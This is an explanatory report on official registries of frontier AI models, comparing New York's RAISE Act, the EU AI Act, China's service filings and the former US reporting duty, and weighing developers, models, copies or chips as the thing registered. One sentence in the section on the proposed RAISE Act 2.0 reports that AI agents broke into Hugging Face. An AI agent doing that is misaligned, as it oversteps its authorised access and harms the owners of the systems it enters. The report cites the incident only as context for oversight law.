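# Registries of Frontier AI Models: Coverage, Grandfathering and Non-compliance

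## What a registry of AI models is and what it is for

A registry of frontier AI models is an official record of the most capable AI models, or of the firms responsible for them, together with a legal duty to register. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, traces government registries from the land maps that early rulers drew up to collect tax to today's registers of companies, cars, medical devices and securities. In her account, all of them require a person, firm or product to be known to a government agency in order to take part lawfully in a country's life.

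Registries have only recently been extended to AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) identifies early versions in China, which announced a registry of algorithms in 2021, and in the EU, whose AI Act requires entries for systems in high-risk fields. New York has since opened a portal where frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

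### The models in question

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. New York's threshold of 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros, and a machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach it. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) by the developer. McKernon and colleagues treat compute as a useful stand-in for a model's general capability, and a developer can calculate it without first determining what the model can do.

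The term "frontier model" has no single meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) reserves it for highly capable general models whose abilities could severely threaten public safety. New York's law instead uses a computing threshold. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, it covers models that were trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations and can adapt to a range of tasks. Hadfield defines the frontier by what the government doesn't yet know. She and her co-authors proposed a threshold just above GPT-4, then OpenAI's largest model, for that reason, not because they thought danger began there. In her view, registering a model does not imply a judgment about its safety.

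Many frontier developers keep their weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama family, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, and more people can obtain them without the developer doing anything further. It therefore helps to have a separate word, holder, for a person or firm that possesses a product subject to registration, whether or not they made it. The developer may be the only holder of a model sold solely as an online service, while a popular open-weight model may have many thousands of holders. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own internal work should have to check that somebody has registered it.

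### Registration, notification and licensing

Car registration is a familiar example of a registry. The owner files some details with a vehicle office, the office records them, and the car may then go on the road. The office does not assess how well the owner drives. For that there is a driving licence, which the authority grants only after the applicant passes a test. Notification requires less than registration or licensing. In England, the organisers of a protest march must tell the police its date and route in advance, but they need not wait for the police to agree.

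Unlike a notification, a registry entry remains in effect after it is filed. Registrants keep it up to date, other people can check against it, and the authority can suspend it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was closer to a notification system. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report the results of certain safety tests. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

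The line between registration and licensing is harder to draw. *AI Regulation*, an essay on a Stanford University site that examines proposals for governing AI, distinguishes them by what the authority does before the activity starts. A licensing body reviews each application, usually against minimum standards, and may refuse it. Registration is closer to ticking a box, and lets the government monitor an activity and respond if something goes wrong. The essay uses a third term, disclosure, for information that firms must give to the public. It also warns that agencies use these names loosely. Hadfield, for example, lists pesticides among the products that American firms must register, but the essay counts the same scheme as licensing because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it. A workable test is to count a scheme as a registry,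 whatever its name, if a complete and truthful filing is enough for the activity to go ahead.

### The case for a registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) started most of the discussion. Published in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, it argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them about the largest models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals were building. It proposed a national office to which developers would describe their largest models in confidence, and a ban on using unregistered ones. McKernon and colleagues developed the idea into a full design the following year. Hadfield co-authored that report too, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the two texts are not independent endorsements. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since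 2018.

Proponents want a registry, first, to give the government information about frontier models. Regulators can usually learn about a product by buying one. They can crash a car or take a medical device apart, and they can often learn from the patent how it works. Hadfield argues that these methods don't work well for frontier models because developers protect their work as trade secrets, outside researchers cannot afford to reproduce the training, and nobody has a settled theory of why a model behaves as it does. With a registry, the government would at least know who is training such models, on what scale, and what the developers have found out about them. McKernon and colleagues add that a series of such filings would improve forecasts of how the technology will develop.

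A registry can also support accountability, on the model of company registration. A firm that registers must name an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf. Without a named agent, plaintiffs and regulators would not know whom to serve. *AI Regulation*, which is otherwise critical of registries, makes a related point about accidents. If three hospitals report harm from an AI system, someone has to be able to tell whether they all mean the same system and whom to call about it, and a registry provides the common name and the contact details.

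McKernon and colleagues also see the registry as a foundation for later rules. Legislators could attach duties to models with particular characteristics, such as outside audits for those above some level of compute or restricted access for those with biological capabilities. The authority would already know which models each duty applied to, instead of having to identify them for every new law.

The last purpose of registries is to build expertise inside the state. Staff who read filings from every frontier developer would learn to judge them, and Hadfield hopes the office could grow into a regulator if one proves necessary. However, *AI Regulation* reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, and creating a registry does not by itself attract specialists to government.

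This case rests mostly on analogy with other industries. *AI Regulation* cites one piece of direct evidence about behaviour, a study by Colleen Honigsberg which found that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements came in. That finding bears on the quality of what registrants report, but not on how many firms would register, and each of the four purposes depends on that number. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly expected even an incomplete registry to be useful, since refusing to register would itself mark a developer out for scrutiny.

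### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about registries is the burden they impose. *AI Regulation* argues that onerous requirements would concentrate AI development in large organisations, which can handle the paperwork. It puts even more weight on the burden on academic and open-source researchers, since much of what outsiders know about large models comes from them. If regulators want information, it argues, "researchers should be mobilized, not encumbered." The registry office could also struggle with the number of filings. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, already held more than 120,000 when the essay was written, and if 1% of those had needed an entry, the office would have had 1,200 filings to read. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out another difficulty, which is that developers now update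 a model's weights almost weekly. If the model is the unit of regulation, regulators have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

Supporters reply that they are asking for very little. Under Hadfield's scheme, developers would run no new tests and meet no standards, and would only record what a well-run company ought to know already. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group related models into families, keep full details only for the most capable, and confirm or correct the entries twice a year. They would also set the threshold above existing models, which only a handful of companies were close to reaching in 2024. This answers the worry about small firms and researchers as long as the threshold stays high. But the less developers have to file, the less the government learns. New York handles the weekly-update problem differently, by registering large developers rather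 than each of their models.

A second objection, which supporters of reporting also raise, is that a registry gathers secrets in one place. McKernon and colleagues note that filings could expose a company's model design, training methods and data sources, some of which would help a careless or hostile group build a dangerous model. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that malicious actors might intercept reports, the officials who receive them might misuse them, and a government might lack the capacity to protect them. They also warn that a developer that must report its safety test results may choose to test less rigorously.

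Part of the reply is that the registry would not hold the models themselves. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly would leave the weights and training data with the developer, so a thief who broke in would get descriptions and not a working model. The filings would go only to the government, much like tax returns. Kolt and colleagues would send the most dangerous findings only to some agencies, and they suggest legal protection for developers whose honest reports might otherwise be used against them in court. These measures reduce the loss from a break-in but don't eliminate it. For example, McKernon and colleagues want each entry to describe the security around a model, which would help someone trying to steal it. The reply also assumes that the government is already competent at guarding technical secrets, while one argument for a registry is that governments are short of technical staff.

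The strongest objection to registration is that it is a first step towards licensing. Much of the opposition to AI regulation is about licensing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how people who would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models want to spare developers "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards." The suspicion has some basis. *AI Regulation* observes that proposals tend to combine registration with stronger measures, and cites the framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, under which one oversight body would both register advanced models and license their deployment. Anderljung and colleagues include licensing deployment, and possibly development, among the approaches governments should consider.

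McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They recommend against including a licensing requirement because they consider AI safety tests too immature to support one. Yet their report lists enforcing licensing systems among the things a registry would make possible, and the 2023 proposal calls registration a foundational step wherever lawmakers want licences. Hadfield went further in 2026, arguing that if buyers had to verify a model's registration, the government could rapidly halt the model's deployment by suspending that registration. An authority that can do this because of risk has one of the main powers of a licensing body, although it uses that power after release rather than before.

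The objection that a registry makes licensing easier is correct, but licensing is a separate political choice and would be hard to carry out. *AI Regulation* points out that the licensing body would need standards for a technology with no fixed purpose, and rules on which updates require a new application. Legislators who want only a registry can write the statute to require the authority to accept any complete filing and to allow suspension only for false or missing information.

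### Coverage

A registry can serve these purposes only for the models it contains. Its coverage is the number of models registered divided by the number that the law requires developers to register. If the law requires developers to register 50 models and they have registered 40, coverage is 40/50, or 80%.

Anyone with access to the registry can count the 40 registered models. Counting the full 50 is harder because the office has no list of the ten models whose developers have sent in nothing. It has to search for them, perhaps through company announcements and press reports. If it finds four of the ten, it will put the total at 44 and report coverage of 91%. If the true total were 80, coverage would be 50%, but the registry would still show the same 40 entries. Missed models always make the registry look more complete than it is, because each one left out makes the estimated total too low.

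The numerator may also need correcting, because cautious developers may register models that fall below the threshold. If five of the 40 entries are below it, only 35 count, and coverage is 70%.

The denominator is harder to estimate for AI models than for cars. Developers hold the compute figures in their own records, and the public may never learn of a model that a company uses only internally. *AI Regulation* adds that where the criterion is a model's capability, regulators may decide that a model falls short and later discover that it meets the criterion when prompted in a new way or connected to other software. The denominator then grows even though nobody has trained a new model.

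Coverage also depends on whether the office counts models or developers. Suppose five developers made the 50 models, and the law requires developers to register instead of models. If four developers register, coverage is again 80%. But if the fifth made 30 of the models, the registered developers made only 20 of the 50, or 40%.

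## Registration duties for frontier AI in force or about to begin

New York registers the companies that develop frontier models, the European Union requires a notification for each model, and China requires a filing for each service offered to the public. A company that had trained four models large enough to fall under both the New York and EU laws, and ran two chatbots in China, would submit one statement in New York, four notifications to the European Commission and two filings to the Chinese internet regulator. The total number of entries in each system is therefore a poor guide to which has better coverage.

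### New York

New York's registration duty is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Mondaq, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and a final version on 27 March 2026, after negotiating changes with the legislature. Most of the Act concerns safety documents and incident reports. Section 1428 of the General Business Law covers registration, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives its full text. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs.

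Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model above the compute threshold. The $500 million revenue test covers the company and its affiliates over the preceding calendar year, so the group of companies that must register can change every January. A developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 would come under the duty at the start of 2028. The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research on AI, and Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium.

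A company may have to register even if its headquarters are outside New York. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A large Californian developer would therefore normally have to file if New Yorkers can use its chatbot.

Most holders of frontier models, such as a bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, have nothing to file under the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. It is less clear whether the Act applies to companies that do substantial further training on another developer's model, and National Law Review advises them to look into this more closely.

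The disclosure statement must give the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. Section 1428 does not require the developer to name its models or say how many it has. A developer files the same statement however many frontier models it has, and does not have to file again merely because it releases another. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially.

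The new state office that runs the register could perhaps narrow this gap without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to allow the office to ask about models on the form. A developer might object that every item the section lists concerns the company.

For now, the public learns about models from transparency reports. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish one on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, and its intended uses. Someone who wanted a list of models could collect the reports from the websites of the companies on New York's register.

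That list would still omit models that companies use only internally, since a company has to publish a report only when it deploys a model. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential. The list would also omit the models of frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. These developers must publish transparency reports too, but they do not register, so no one could use the register to find their websites.

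The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the appointment of its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Specialists in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join DIGIT, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

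Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that New York opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. That gave developers a little over seven weeks to register. A company sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the statement. The state can take action against companies that fail to register, but The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

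Large frontier developers pay for the administration of the whole Act, not just the register. The department divides its direct and indirect costs among them in "pro rata shares", but section 1428 does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of companies or something else. The state budget includes $10.4 million for implementing the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If registrants split that sum equally, five companies would pay about $2.1 million each, and ten would pay about $1 million each. The actual assessments may differ because the budget includes the initial cost of building computer systems.

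Even a $2.1 million fee is only about 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, so the fee alone is unlikely to deter many developers from registering. It may also improve coverage, because companies that share a fixed cost each pay more when another company stays out, which gives them a reason to report that company to the state.

DIGIT must maintain and publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. The law sets no date for the first edition. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, so a list published before then could omit companies that intend to comply. DIGIT must leave out the contact details, and the section does not require it to publish the ownership information. It is unclear whether a member of the public could obtain a complete statement on request. The Act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's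 freedom of information law, but section 1428 does not exempt disclosure statements.

The list will show which developers have registered, but the law does not require DIGIT to estimate which others should have. From 2028, the office must produce an annual report on safety incidents, other relevant developments and any changes it recommends to the Act. In that report it could discuss developers that failed to register, but it does not have to.

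New York has created a registry rather than a licensing system, although it bans developers from operating without a current statement. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement from a developer that has paid its share.

### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). An amendment in March 2026 replaced that test with one based on revenue. A bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October 2026 would change the definition again, applying to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's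 RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). The new definition is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product and so may have little revenue.

Developers would also have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use their models to speed up the development of new ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. A senior officer would certify the company's filings, and outside auditors would examine its safety practices every year, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

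The state would license the examiners who assess developers' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that regulators and the public currently depend on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who speak out, who sometimes sacrifice their careers by doing so. He cited the investigation into OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, in which outside researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days to work.

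The largest change would be in how the state could use the information. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research, where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. A developer that filed everything correctly might still have to slow or stop its work.

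Critics have warned that registration leads to stronger controls, and here legislators proposed such controls before the first registration deadline had passed. This is weak evidence for the critics. The bill is still only a proposal, and its sponsors justify it by pointing to recent safety incidents and could have written it even if New York had no register.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with New York's law as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

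SB 53 does not create a register of developers, and The Paypers' account of SB 315 does not describe one either. Without a register, a state that relies on published documents has to work out for itself which developers have not published theirs. California may be able to use New York's list to find them. Mondaq notes that the two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so most companies on New York's list should also be large frontier developers under California's law. The list will not help California find developers that have avoided both states' requirements.

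### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, whatever its revenue. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

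A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", which can be much earlier. Suppose a company approves a training run on 1 March, expects it to finish in July, and calculates from its plans that the run will use 3 × 10^25 operations. It already knows the model will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission by 15 March, when training may have barely started. If it starts another run of the same size in September, it must notify the Commission again. In New York, a developer with a current statement on file would not have to add anything for either run.

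The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The provider can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficient, the model stays in the class. A company can therefore notify without conceding that its model is dangerous, and there could be more notifications than models that the Commission finally keeps in the class.

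A provider must notify the Commission but does not need its consent to continue training or to release the model. Its notification becomes part of a lasting official record.

**Designation.** If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's size, abilities and number of users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only with new and detailed reasons.

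The European Commission can add a model to the EU's record even if the provider has not notified the Commission, whereas New York's list contains only developers that have filed. The EU's record could therefore be more complete than the notifications alone, to the extent that the Commission can find unnotified models. The Commission will easily notice a popular chatbot, but it may miss a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories.

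Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date. The article sets no date for the first edition, and the Commission's page on it does not include a list or name any models. Anyone without access to an official list has to infer which models qualify from company statements and outside estimates of training compute.

Even an up-to-date list may not include everything the Commission knows, because the duty to publish is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. A company that notifies the Commission early in a training run may well argue that the model's existence is confidential. The public list would then be incomplete for models still in training, although the Commission would have a record of them.

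The Act also creates a separate EU database for high-risk AI systems. The previous section cited this database, not the Article 52 list of models with systemic risk, as an early example of an AI registry. Whether a system belongs in the database depends mainly on what it is used for. Software that ranks job applicants can belong there even if it runs on a small, old model, and a frontier model does not need an entry simply because it is powerful. If a company built a recruitment product on a frontier model, the product could appear in the database and the model on the Article 52 list. Counting the database's entries is therefore of almost no use for measuring the coverage of frontier models.

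### China

China's rules apply to services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The duty covers services for the public in mainland China that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that regulators in practice apply to most chatbots and other general content generators. The rules have no compute threshold and do not cover research and internal use where the company offers nothing to the public.

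In China, a company normally submits its filing to the provincial internet office, which examines it and passes it to the national regulator. Officials test how the service answers questions, especially politically sensitive ones, and the company waits for the result before launching. Because a complete filing is not enough to launch, the system is closer to licensing than its usual English name, "filing", suggests. Developers whose products simply call a model that has already completed the process can use a shorter local registration.

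The Cyberspace Administration publishes the name, company and filing number of each service that has completed the filing process. It announced that 302 services had done so by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and that local offices had registered another 105 applications. By 31 March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. The total is probably much higher now, given how quickly it was rising.

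These numbers are large next to the handful of companies that New York expects, but most of the services are not at the frontier. A company can file several services that share one model, and even a small model built for a narrow trade must be filed if the public can use it. A very powerful model that its developer kept for internal use would not appear on the list. China's public list is the longest of the regimes covered here, but it is among the least informative about who has trained the largest models.

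Chinese regulators act against services that have not filed. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against misuse of AI that targeted unfiled services, among others. It reported in June that regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products in the first phase, including apps, small programs inside larger apps, and automated agents. That total includes products that broke other rules, and many were probably applications without models of their own, so it can't be compared with the 346 filed services to estimate coverage. It does suggest that a good number of small providers were operating outside the rules nearly two years after the rules took effect.

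### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the federal reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report to the Department of Commerce, starting while they were still planning a model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Reports covered planned training, security, ownership of the weights and safety test results.

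The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. These reports might have helped the department find developers that had failed to report, since training above the threshold requires a large cluster. Officials could have asked each owner what the cluster was for. New York's register has no equivalent requirement.

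In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It estimated that no more than 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds, which gives a rough indication of how few companies a threshold of 10^26 would have reached in 2024. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The companies' reports were confidential and the department never published a list of those that had filed, so the episode offers little evidence about how many developers complied.

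### The conflict between federal and state law

The Trump administration has opposed separate state rules for AI. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, including through a new AI Litigation Task Force. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later. A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. Hochul called the federal approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions."

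An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A court would have to strike down the RAISE Act, or Congress would have to preempt (override) it. New York kept preparing and opened the portal 11 months after the order.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is partly meant to avoid differing state rules.

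The FRONTIER Act's effect on state laws has since become less certain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

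Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes how the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The bill includes a register of the outside evaluators who would review developers, rather than of models. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

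Neither proposal would clearly preempt New York's register. Registration is not among the three subjects that Baker Botts lists for Anthropic's draft. Under Trahan's changes, New York could argue that its law is stricter because it requires a statement that federal law does not. Developers might reply that the register exists only to support safety duties that Congress has taken over, and should therefore be preempted too. The outcome would depend on the wording of the federal law.

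Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can allow developers to report incidents under a federal standard if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to New York's. The Act has no similar provision for disclosure statements, so a developer that reported to the federal government would still have to register in New York unless Congress or a court decided otherwise. At the start of December 2026, the 1 January deadline still stood.

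California and Illinois are absent from the following comparison because their laws work through publication, incident reports and audits.

| Regime | Who must file | What triggers the duty | When | With whom | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million | Developing, deploying or operating a model above 10^26 operations, wholly or partly in New York | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | A list of developers that have filed (no date set for the first edition) |
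| European Union, in force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A model meeting the condition for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of the provider knowing that it will | European Commission | A list of models, subject to trade secrets (no date set for the first edition) |
| China, in force | Providers of generative AI services that could influence or mobilise the public | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | Before launch, in practice | Cyberspace Administration, through provincial offices | Names of filed services and companies, with filing numbers |
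| US federal duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models and holders of very large computing clusters | Planning or training a model above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data), or having a large cluster | Ongoing (quarterly under a proposed rule) | Department of Commerce | No list of companies |

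## Choosing what must be registered

Legislators setting up a registry have to choose a unit, meaning the thing that gets its own entry, and a threshold for which units must be registered. New York chose developers as the unit, and the EU chose models. They could also have chosen individual copies of a model, or the chips that train and run it.

### Developers

A register of developers has the fewest entries. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models, identified 33 models with training compute of at least 10^25 operations in a tally from about mid-2025. Twelve developers had made them, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two models, one from xAI and one from Anthropic, had estimated training compute above New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. With so few potential registrants, an office can telephone every company that misses the deadline.

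Such a register identifies who is responsible. But as in New York, it need not show how many models each company has, and it leaves out anyone who holds a model but has not trained one.

Registering developers is practical because the office does not have to classify every model. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Opus 4, so an outsider cannot tell whether that model is above New York's threshold. The office would not need to settle this if Anthropic had another model that was clearly above the threshold.

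### Models

A register of models would have dozens of entries today and perhaps a few hundred by the end of the decade. Each entry can describe a model's compute, training data and test results, so the government learns both who the developer is and what it has built.

Deciding what counts as one model is difficult. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only models that had their own large training run. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A registry that gave every variant its own entry would be much longer, with many nearly identical entries.

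Once people download an open-weight model, a register of models shows only that the model exists, not who is running it or what they have changed.

### Copies

Registering copies would fill that gap, because the authority would know where each copy of a dangerous model was and could warn every holder about a newly discovered flaw.

The number of registrants could be enormous. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Most of those downloads must have been repeats or small models, but if only one in a thousand went to a separate holder of a large model, a million holders would have to register. Open weights are also common. In data up to 2024, Epoch AI found that almost half of models above 10^23 operations had downloadable weights.

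Compliance with a rule that every copy of a model be registered would probably be very poor. A copy is a set of files with no serial number, and anyone who has it can duplicate it without telling the developer or the authority. For closed models the word "copy" is also ambiguous, since a developer may load the same weights onto thousands of servers. Counting holders instead of files removes this ambiguity but doesn't prevent undisclosed copying.

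A narrower law could require only companies that host open-weight models for paying customers to register. These companies advertise their services, so an office could find them. But the law would not cover people who run a model privately, including anyone who wants to hide what they are doing with it.

### Hardware

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. A government can therefore register the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of a treaty to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would do much more than create a registry, but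 a registry could borrow its definition of a chip cluster.

A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more combined computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. The treaty would require every covered cluster to be in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, inspections and intelligence work.

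Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals, but it would affect many institutions because three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed it. The limit is this low because the treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations. At full speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take two years to reach 10^24 and about 200 years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26.

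A registry concerned only with frontier models could set a much higher limit. President Biden's 2023 order covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Such a cluster, roughly 100,000 H100s, could reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in under 12 days. The cluster limit was arguably too high, because a cluster a tenth of the size would not have had to report but could, at full speed, train a model above the threshold in about four months.

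The number of registrants depends heavily on this choice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is enough for about 125,000 clusters of the smallest size MIRI would cover. The real number of clusters would be far smaller, since most such chips go into very large data centres. Even so, MIRI's limit could produce thousands of registrants, compared with a few dozen at most under the limit in Biden's order.

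A hardware register can reveal a company able to train a frontier model before the company has a model or any revenue, but it does not show how the chips are used. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that only about 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release. Even within research and development, final training runs account for a minority of spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The owner of a cluster is often a cloud company that rents it to others, so the register may not name the developer.

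Some chips would also escape registration, because smugglers have a reason not to register them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Of the four units, developers seem the best for a small office to register first, provided that each must also list its models. Hardware reports would be a useful second source because they come from companies other than the developers. Registering copies looks unworkable for any model that people can freely download.

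### Thresholds

Most proposals set the threshold by training compute, but the number varies widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that give figures would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. It cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly.

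The threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, giving a regulator a steady workload. Such a rule makes more sense if the main concern is unfamiliar abilities. But if models become dangerous at some absolute level of ability, it will eventually stop covering models that are as dangerous as ever. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may keep secret.

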